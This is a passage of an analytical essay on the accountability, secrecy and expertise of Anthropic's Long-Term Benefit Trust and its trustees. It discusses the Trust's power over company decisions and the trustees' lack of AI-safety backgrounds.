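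The trustees are even harder for outsiders to hold to account, since they choose their own colleagues and successors. Anthropic replies that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and must consult it about new trustees. Having no financial interest does protect against greed, though Cuéllar's move showed the limits of that protection. Consulting the company doesn't make the trustees answerable to anyone outside it.

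Secrecy makes this worse. In October, loops complained that Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement or a separate Voting Agreement that might restrict whom the trustees can elect. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the Trust opaque but said it could stop company decisions. That claim has some basis because, according to loops, Anthropic has to warn the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to stop the action through their directors, but with a seat empty they might lack the votes.

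Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four trustees' backgrounds support his view. Anthropic says in the S-1 that the Trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but the trustees made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. Narasimhan and Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, did not come from AI safety either.

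Shah's comment on Bernanke's appointment is a partial answer. He said the institutions built around AI will matter as much as the technology, and someone who has run a central bank through a crisis knows a lot about institutions. Trustees and directors can also hire specialists. But they would have to recognise when Anthropic's own experts were wrong, which would be easier if at least one of them had worked on the problem.
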